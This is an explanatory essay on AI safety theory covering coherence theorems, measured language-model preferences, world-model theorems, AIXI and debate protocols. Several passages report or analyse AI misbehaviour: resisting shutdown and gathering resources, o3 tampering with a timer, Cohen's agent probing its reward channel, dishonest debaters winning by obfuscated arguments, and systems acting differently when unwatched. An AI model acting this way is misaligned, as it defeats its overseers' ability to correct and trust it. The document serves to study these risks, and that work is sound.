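- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

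An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents them. The travel assistant's preferences violate Transitivity, so no utility function over the three trips represents them.

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent must have preferences of this kind to avoid "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, later argued that a family of theorems leads to expected utility from different directions, and that no rival theory has comparable support. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. The first premise is that theorems show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second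 is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such AI will look like an expected utility maximiser. People who make this argument often add that such a system would probably gather resources and resist shutdown.

### The step that needs complete preferences

Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses or exploitation, and neither is Leonard Savage's version, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, so they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Showing that an agent that avoids sure losses must maximise expected utility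 therefore requires a money-pump argument for Completeness.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, in which case adding any small bonus to one option makes it prefer that option. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Or it may have what philosophers call a preferential gap, which a small bonus doesn't close. In Thornley's example, someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them after a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out such gaps. An agent that always has to pick something may still have them, because it may pick arbitrarily.

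Suppose another travel assistant has a gap in its preferences between a week in Rome and a week in a mountain hut. It holds the Rome ticket. The trader offers to swap it for the hut at no charge, then offers to swap the hut back for Rome if the assistant pays €20. The assistant's preferences don't forbid either swap. If it accepts both, it has the Rome ticket again and €20 less.

If the assistant's preferences were complete, having no preference between Rome and the hut would mean being indifferent between them. Since Rome is better than Rome minus €20, Transitivity would then make the hut better than Rome minus €20, and the assistant would refuse to pay. With a gap, this inference fails, so its preferences allow it to pay. But they don't require it to, so the pump argument fails. The assistant can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.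 Having turned down Rome, it refuses Rome minus €20 and keeps the hut.

Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only by ruling out B, which is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have taken A in the first place. An agent without foresight could turn down A and then have only worse options left.

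Completeness matters for the other axioms too. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume complete preferences. The Continuity argument shows only that some agents would pay a fixed sum, such as one cent, to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of something terrible. That isn't a sure loss, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a defect.

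Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small theorem. It assumes that a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and that no round trip has a positive total price. It follows that if the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it will not pay to go from world 3 back to world 1, because the round trip would then be a money pump. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes Completeness, since the function gives an exact price for every pair of worlds. The two agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left an assumption unstated, as people usually do when they describe a theorem in English.

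### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah had earlier argued that even if advanced AI maximises expected utility, little follows about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. For any policy, we can assign utility 1 to each history in which every action is the one the policy would choose at that point, and 0 to all other histories. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises such a function, and so does the travel assistant that pays €15 to end up where it began. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a traveller who pays an airline to fly to Paris and then pays it again to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris and return.

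The assistant with the preferential gap also shows this. No utility function over trips represents its preferences, but one over whole histories reproduces everything it does. So whether an agent "can be represented as a utility maximiser" depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome, just as the shutdown vote depended on whether the modeller split the off state into ten.

Grace replies to Shah that a consideration can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling anything out. An agent's behaviour may also look consistent from outside while its internal preferences conflict. For example, an assistant might agree to a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrade to a $7 one for the morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It may have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has paid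 an extra dollar a week for nothing. It then has a reason to change, its makers have a reason to fix it, and a more consistent competitor has an advantage. Grace expects the corrected system to resemble the old one with less waste, rather than to start preferring one exact sequence of purchases. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

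Others reply that training supplies the missing step. Developers reward a system for results, so a habit of losing resources in circular trades lowers its score, and training tends to remove it. That seems right, but it relies on the premise that training makes the system care about results rather than about its own sequence of actions, which the axioms don't establish. Capable AI may well pursue goals, but most of the evidence for that would have to come from how developers train systems.

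How hard training or competition pushes towards consistency also depends on how much harm inconsistency does. A money pump loses an agent money only if somebody finds it and runs it. Consistent preferences also don't protect the assistant from a trader who lies to it or forecasts prices better than it can. Consistency takes computation too, and calculating exact expected utilities over a detailed description of the world takes an infeasible amount. Companies in fiercely competitive markets still let their boards vote, although majority voting can produce inconsistent preferences. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. All this supports the weaker conclusion that capable systems will probably be roughly consistent in choices that they often face and where mistakes have serious consequences. Grace also leaves open how strong the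 pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

### Measuring a language model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how far language models' preferences fit a utility function. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The model had to say which it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and chose the values that best fitted the answers. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

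Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 69 per cent of the time.

A utility function fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle such as the travel assistant's, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, and in larger models these predictions were nearly as accurate as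 the utilities fitted to the answers. This is some evidence that the utility function corresponds to something inside the model as well as to a pattern in its answers.

The study did not really test Completeness, because the models were not allowed to decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in, and larger models were more decisive. In close cases, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered "B", regardless of the order of the options. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a model with a preferential gap could answer in the same way.

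A bonus test could tell the two apart, but it would need far more than ten or twenty answers. If the variances add up to 1, a bonus worth 0.1 should raise how often an indifferent model chooses an option from 50 to 54 per cent. It would take around 600 answers for that change to exceed twice the standard error.

The study's evidence on time gives less support to the idea that models are becoming ideal utility maximisers. GPT-4o valued delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and such curves fitted larger models better. A hyperbolic discounter can be open to a money pump. Suppose it values a sum due in t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it values $1,000 in 12 months at $455 and $1,080 in 13 months at $470, so today it would pay a small fee to swap the first for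 the second. A year later, if it discounts by the same formula from that date, it will pay another fee to swap back. Mazeika and colleagues compared only money now with money later, so they did not show a model reversing its preference. But a model's preferences among outcomes such as kayaks and poverty rates can become more consistent while its preferences about when to receive money remain inconsistent.

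It is also unclear how stable these preferences are. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long software log before the questions. But the answers implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, while the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright, so two measurements of what might be called a single preference can disagree. Neither measurement shows what the model would do during a task. During one task, o3 tampered with a timer even though it gave the right answers about what its user wanted. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

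### What a capable agent must know

The second candidate for X, a model of the world, also has an early theorem that people often cite for more than it proves. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem actually shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call this rule for choosing actions a model. But a device that takes the same action in every state also follows such a rule, and that rule can't be used to predict anything.

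Richens and colleagues set out to prove something closer to what people wanted from that theorem. They model the environment as a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent sees the complete state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent chooses each action based on its goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

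They don't assume that the agent has a utility function, plans, or satisfies any of the four axioms. They assume only that it is competent. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least

(1 − δ) × the best chance that any agent could have

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. This is the regret condition, regret being the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result.

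The proof extracts probabilities from the agent by offering it bets on the results of its own actions. Suppose a cleaning robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7. Its goal is to keep returning to the door until it has pushed it ten times. It can succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The two options require different actions, so an observer can see which one the robot picks. When r is 6, the better choice is "more than six", which has a 65 per cent chance. When r rises to 7, the better choice switches to "at most seven", which has a 62 per cent chance.

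An observer who knows nothing about the door can increase r from 0 and watch for the switch. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always within one of ten times the probability that the door opens. So if the switch comes at 7, the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. With 1,000 pushes and a switch at 700, it is between 0.699 and 0.701. The observer can recover the whole table of probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and possible next state.

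Imperfect agents give blurrier answers. If δ is 0.5, the robot needs only half the best possible chance of success, so it can choose either option when r is 6 or 7. The switch might then come at 6, 7 or 8. Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.10 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500. It falls below 0.01 only when n is nearly 5,000. The error tends to zero as n grows for any δ below 1, so even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if it meets the condition for long enough sequences.

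But the bound allows large relative errors about rare events. Suppose a machine catches fire once in 1,000 uses. With δ = 0.1 and n = 500, the maximum error is about 0.002, so a recovered model in which the chance of fire is zero would be within the bound. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about rare accidents, which often matter most for safety.

An agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve in one step needs to know even less. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any useful information about the probabilities from its behaviour. For example, a robot that must immediately get through one of two doors needs to know which is more likely to open, but not how likely either is.

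### What "world model" means here

"World model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for models that predict how an environment changes, for video generators, for learned simulators, and for models that predict observations and actions together. Interpretability researchers also use it for a network's internal representation of the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is a table of approximate transition probabilities that someone can work out from the agent's policy.

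An agent can therefore "contain" a world model without ever consulting one. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent chooses actions, so it would apply even to an enormous lookup table that listed a good action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The recovered probabilities approximate those of the real environment, within the error bound, and need not be the agent's own beliefs. To recover the agent's beliefs, the researchers replace the regret condition with the assumption that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, which presupposes that it has one.

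What an agent must know also depends on whether "general" means good at many goals or good in many environments, and being good in many environments requires more knowledge. Suppose two features of an environment always change together, and one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which is the cause, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent must learn causal relations to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in the environment itself.

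Even with these limits, the result has an advantage over the coherence argument, because competence is easier to measure than whether an agent's preferences are complete. It also gives a reason to doubt that developers can build very general agents that don't learn how the world works. Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. For a large system, however, engineers would first need a practical extraction method, and the extracted model could still omit rare dangers.

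### Does the theorem cover a language model agent?

A language model agent that handles a company's email, files and bookings sees only what its software shows it, not the complete state of the company's servers or what customers are thinking. Websites change their rules, so the probabilities don't stay fixed. Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, whereas the original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Nobody can usually calculate the best chance any agent could have of completing a real task, so nobody can calculate δ either.

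The world-model theorem also requires that the agent be able to get from every state to every other, but the agent can't unsend an email that a customer has read, or recover a file if no copy exists. This requirement conflicts with the corollary about shutdown in the previous section, which needs an off state that the agent can never leave. So the two results can't both apply to the same model of the same system, even though people might want to cite both in a single argument about a very capable AI.

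*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes some of these obstacles. It allows for partial observation and randomness, and it weakens the competence condition. The agent still has to handle goals of depth n, but only those of width 2, where width is the number of different sub-goals in a goal. This brings the theorem closer to real agents, but someone still has to show that a given agent does well enough on such goals.

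Richens and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent fails the regret condition. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, this error shrank at about the rate in the theorem. This is encouraging evidence that good average performance may be enough. But an office has far more than 20 states, and the average error can be low even when the error about one dangerous action is large.

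### Checking the preconditions one by one

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to apply a selection theorem to a real system. Begin by specifying what counts as the agent and what counts as an outcome. An outcome might be a completed booking or the whole history of how the agent made it. Then list the theorem's preconditions, find a way to measure each one, and work out what happens to the conclusion if it holds only approximately. For the office agent, the list might begin like this:

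| Precondition | A way to measure it | If it holds only roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive preferences | Offer three options in pairs and count cycles | The agent may lose money, but only where someone offers the right trades |
| Complete preferences | Add small bonuses to options it does not rank | No utility function over those options represents it exactly |
| Complete view of the state | Change something hidden and see whether the best action changes | The original world-model proof fails, and a proof for partial observation is needed |
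| Fixed probabilities | Repeat the same action in the same state over several weeks | The recovered values may be out of date |
| Low regret on long goals | Set long tasks whose best possible success rate is known | The error bound widens as δ rises |
| Every state reachable from every other | List the actions that nobody can undo | The proof fails, though it may still hold in a test environment that the agent can reset |

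The last column is usually the hardest to fill in. For regret, we can use the formula from Richens and colleagues to calculate how much accuracy is lost as δ rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no comparable formula. A single preferential gap is enough to prevent any utility function from representing an agent's preferences. Yet if the gap is between Fabergé eggs and wedding albums, an agent that books business trips may still do all its work just as a utility maximiser would. To predict its bookings, a user needs a different result that shows how far an agent's choices can depart from a maximiser's when its preferences are incomplete only between certain options.

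The way engineers measure an agent can also change which system the conclusion is about. Suppose they copy the company's files into a test environment and give the agent a command that restores every file and message to its original state. The agent can then return to the start from any state, and from there get to any other reachable state. The engineers can also calculate the best possible success rate, because they wrote the rules. If the agent passes their tests and the other preconditions hold, they can recover a model with a known error. But it will be a model of the test environment, where deleted files can always be restored, and not of the company's real system.

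## What do results about unlimited computation say about machines that can be built?

Some of the best-known models in AI safety theory describe agents with no limit on computation. The most famous is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. His 2003 paper *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If that is right, theorems about AIXI might describe what real machines approach as they improve.

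### The formula for AIXI

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this goes on until a last cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

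This last sum is a version of the Solomonoff prior, an idea Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each program is a hypothesis about how the environment works. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The square brackets contain the total future reward, and averaging it with these weights gives the expected reward. The alternating "max" and "Σ" represent planning, in which AIXI considers every action, every possible response, every action it could take next, and so on to the last cycle.

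Suppose only two programs still fit a robot's experience. In the 10-bit program, the left door always gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the 12-bit program, the left door gives 1 and the right door gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the robot assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, it goes left, because the right door's expected reward is only 0.6. With three cycles left, it tries the right door first. If the reward is 3, it keeps choosing that door and gets 9 in total. Otherwise it goes back to the left door and gets 2. The average total is 3.4, compared with 3 for always going left. So AIXI explores when it has time to use what it learns, without a separate rule for curiosity.

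Solomonoff's method also works for pure prediction, where the agent's actions don't affect the data. If a computable probability law generates the data and a predictor that knows the law makes E errors, the method makes at most on the order of √E more. AIXI was meant to extend this strong guarantee from prediction to action.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of the total weight rises towards the true value, but it can't calculate how much is still missing.

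Hutter's 2012 article describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some ordinary program could produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, though nobody would know when they were close. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that the usual definition for an agent with an infinite lifetime is not limit-computable, partly because it is hard to determine whether two actions are exactly tied and partly because the definition includes only futures in which the agent survives forever. They make it limit-computable by changing how it calculates future reward and by accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal agent needs to be at least limit-computable, since otherwise the model would be useless as a guide to practical research.

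Hutter also constructed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per cycle. Its computation time is on the order of t·2^l. If t is a microsecond and l is 100 bits, about enough to store a 12-letter word, this is about 40 million billion years.

An approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the sum over all programs with a data compression method, and the full search with sampling. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. This shows that the approximation works on small games, but it is weaker evidence for theorems about AIXI itself, because the approximation leaves out most of what makes AIXI powerful in theory.

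### An agent outside its own world

Like Alexei, the video game player in *Embedded Agency*, AIXI chooses actions by a rule that nothing in its environment can alter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. If a robot running AIXI dropped an anvil on its own computer, the robot would stop, but AIXI in the mathematical model would keep choosing actions.

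AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same is true if the environment contains a second agent that runs AIXI. The guarantees about learning assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, so they don't cover either case.

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this version, which they call joint AIXI, in a very simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would soon see that the reward always matches the output, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this. They chose those sequences to be as difficult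 as possible, and joint AIXI might never produce them. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities always add up to 1 fixes the failure in any deterministic environment.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer another approach, which gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. The agent can then consider worlds that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate such an oracle in the limit, so this version is also closer to being computable than AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computation, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open how it would treat the prospect of improving itself, a question that many people in AI safety would like a theory of agency to answer.

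### Is AIXI the most intelligent possible agent?

Hutter's 2012 article calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem and calls the theory "sound", meaning only that it has no internal contradictions. One reason the article gives for calling AIXI optimal is that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This includes the policy of a robot that drives into the same wall forever. If a rival policy gets more reward in some environment, there must be a first point at which the two policies act differently. The class also contains an environment that is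 identical up to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever if the robot drives into the wall and nothing if it does anything else. The rival does worse in that environment. The same argument works for any policy and any rival.

Hutter's other main argument for AIXI's optimality uses a measure of intelligence he developed with Shane Legg. The measure averages a policy's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score, but the score depends on which environments count as simple, which in turn depends on the programming language used to describe them. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that no such limit holds for AIXI.

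"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" takes any computable policy, such as "stay at the dock", and adds an environment called hell to the prior. As long as the robot stays at the dock, this environment behaves just as the ordinary Solomonoff weights would predict. If the robot ever leaves, it gets zero reward forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives hell 100 times as much weight as all the ordinary hypotheses together. Leaving is then worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if the ordinary hypotheses predict the maximum reward. If staying is worth 0.02, the robot stays. If hell isn't real, the robot never finds out, because hell and the ordinary hypotheses make the same predictions as long as it stays.

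With such a "dogmatic" prior, AIXI can behave almost exactly like any computable policy the designer picks, as long as that policy's expected reward does not fall too low. For example, if AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, it could be right only a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time. An AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the lowest possible intelligence under the original weights, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the highest under other weights.

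Leike and Hutter accept that a language with a hell built into it is unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural language. Requiring the language to run ordinary programs with few extra bits would not exclude the dogmatic language in the example, which needs only seven. So the claim that AIXI defines optimal intelligence holds only for a particular prior. AIXI does best by its own prior, but by definition so does any agent that maximises expected reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

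This also affects arguments that use AIXI-like agents to predict danger. Michael Cohen and colleagues' agent, for example, tested whether its reward came from the box or the camera because it expected to lose little by testing. An agent whose prior led it to expect hell if it held a piece of paper in front of the camera wouldn't run the test. In a real network, the biases of its architecture and training act as the prior, so engineers would have to study those biases before predicting which experiments the network would try.

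An agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible in the situations it finds itself in, whatever language its designers choose. But to do this, it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can meet the same standard by falling into a trap where it gets almost no reward, since even a perfect agent could do no better there.

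### The case for starting with unlimited computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have defended studying agents with unlimited computing power as "the methodology of unbounded analysis". They argue that we should first ask how we would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited, because if we can't solve it even then, we don't understand it.

The article *unbounded analysis* uses the history of chess as its main example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because a chess move doesn't follow from the position in the way that the next step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. No computer could run it, but Shannon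 understood what sort of work a chess program had to do, which Poe had not. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 47 years later.

On this view, AIXI's failures are useful because they show theorists what they don't yet understand. AIXI is an exact program for a reward-maximising agent outside its world, but it no longer solves the problem once the agent can damage its own hardware. The article also warns of ways theorists can fool themselves. One is to add a symbol for "the value of everything that happens to my own hardware" without saying how to calculate it, which hides the problem in the symbol. Another is to study how an agent might safely build a successor by assuming that it can simulate the successor exactly. The agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so the model would exclude the case that matters, in which the successor is at least as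 capable.

This is a good argument about understanding, but people can build things they don't understand. Developers now train networks to do tasks that nobody could write a program for, even with an infinitely fast computer. So developers may not need a theory of the ideal agent to build a capable system, and the theory may not describe the system they get.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a stronger objection in an online exchange with Alex Turner. Ngo argued that AIXI is brute-force search, which differs from intelligence and only looks the same in the infinite limit. Similarly, a table that lists the best action in every situation is a cheat sheet rather than a skill. Ngo compared such models to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Studying Blockhead would teach us little about how people think, however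 well it talked.

Turner replied that physicists start with simplified models, such as spherical cows, and then account for the differences that matter. A theory of ideal agents can also rule out some behaviour without predicting the rest. For example, Turner couldn't predict how Kasparov would open a game, but could say that he wouldn't let a beginner win in two moves. Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error.

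Other defenders point out that Shannon's impossible search led to a practical one, which looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. But many methods approach the same ideal, and the ideal doesn't determine which of them work well when stopped early. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … approaches π, and its first ten terms give 3.04. A series that John Machin found in 1706 gives 3.1416 after only four terms. Because both series have the same limit, the limit can't explain why Machin's gets closer in fewer terms. Likewise, if a chess program or a trained network plays well, the explanation must lie in how it uses its limited computation.

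Some results about agents with unlimited computation also apply to real machines, namely those that show what no policy can do. For example, no policy learns to act optimally in every computable environment, and that includes any policy a real machine could run. But a real machine only has to cope with the world it is in, so even this result may not matter much in practice.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

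Debate is a method for training AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI system gives an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge settles the small point they end up disagreeing on. Suppose an argument has a million steps. The first debater splits it into ten parts, the opponent picks a part to dispute, and the first debater then splits that part the same way. After six rounds, the judge has to check only one step.

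Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, with debate, a judge with limited computation could correctly judge much harder problems than it could alone. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that they assumed the debaters have unlimited computation, and studies an alternative in which a single AI has to convince the judge.

The assumption of unlimited computation matters because of what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 1,000 parts, at least one of which must be false, and finding a false one would take years. An opponent with unlimited computation finds it at once, so honesty wins, as the theorem guarantees. A real opponent may have to guess, and if only one part is false, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it, so the dishonest debater almost always wins. This is a singular limit, as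 with the puck on frictionless ice, because extra computation doesn't help the opponent until it has enough to find the flaw. Such arguments also appeared in empirical work on debate in 2020.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid this problem by changing the rules of debate. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the task alone, and the number of questions for human judges doesn't grow with the task's difficulty. For example, a human rater might check a fixed number of sentences from a contract of any length. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, rather than expand only the part in dispute.

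*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the splitting of claims into parts. A prover, Alice, divides a claim, and an estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and they debate that part further. In the case of the 1,000 parts, Bob can give each one a probability of 99.9 per cent, which is what one would expect if exactly one part were false. Alice can't show that any of these numbers is wrong because she doesn't know which part is false, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

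But Bob could give the same probabilities if all 1,000 parts were true, and Alice would struggle to prove that 99.9 per cent should have been 100. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose her conclusion needs only 600 of the 1,000 parts to be true. Bob's probabilities imply one false part on average, so the chance of more than 400 is below 0.3 per cent, even if the errors tend to occur together, and her argument still succeeds. If she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Bob's guarantee against false claims doesn't need stability, so the protocol is more prone to reject true claims than to accept false ones.

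An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each part. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error.

### What a safety case for debate still has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer cites a debate theorem in one, it also has to support several empirical claims:

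- Training makes both debaters good at the game. The theorem describes equilibria, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy, and real training may stop somewhere else.
- People answer the small questions well enough. The model represents human judgement as a function that returns an answer to any question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow this function to be random and have checked one of their main theorems in Lean, but Lean can't check whether tired raters behave like the function.
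- The important questions have arguments that are stable and that the prover can find. This seems plausible for code with many overlapping tests, and less so for a long mathematical proof in which a single wrong step ruins the result.
- The system stays honest in use. The theorem covers questions drawn from the same distribution as those in training, and a system may behave differently when it no longer expects anyone to judge the debate.
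- Occasional errors are tolerable. The guarantee is about almost all questions, so a system could meet it and still give a false answer to the one question on which a disaster depends.

Experiments so far address only part of this list. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges. Those results provide little evidence about human raters or questions whose answers nobody knows.

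### How large is the constant?

Theorems of this kind often show how the amount of computation or human input needed grows with the size of the problem, but not how large that amount is. If the number of questions put to humans doesn't grow, it could still be 10 or 10 million. For a problem of size n, a method that takes 1,000n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps only when n is above 1,000.

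Leike and Hutter show that a constant that is negligible over an infinite future can matter a great deal over a finite one. They construct a programming language in which every program must begin with m extra bits, one for each cycle of AIXI's life. Each bit determines whether the program swaps the agent's two possible actions in that cycle. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. For pure prediction, switching to this language adds at most a fixed number of errors, roughly m, which is negligible if the agent makes predictions forever. But if the agent lives for only m cycles, that bound allows every prediction to be wrong.

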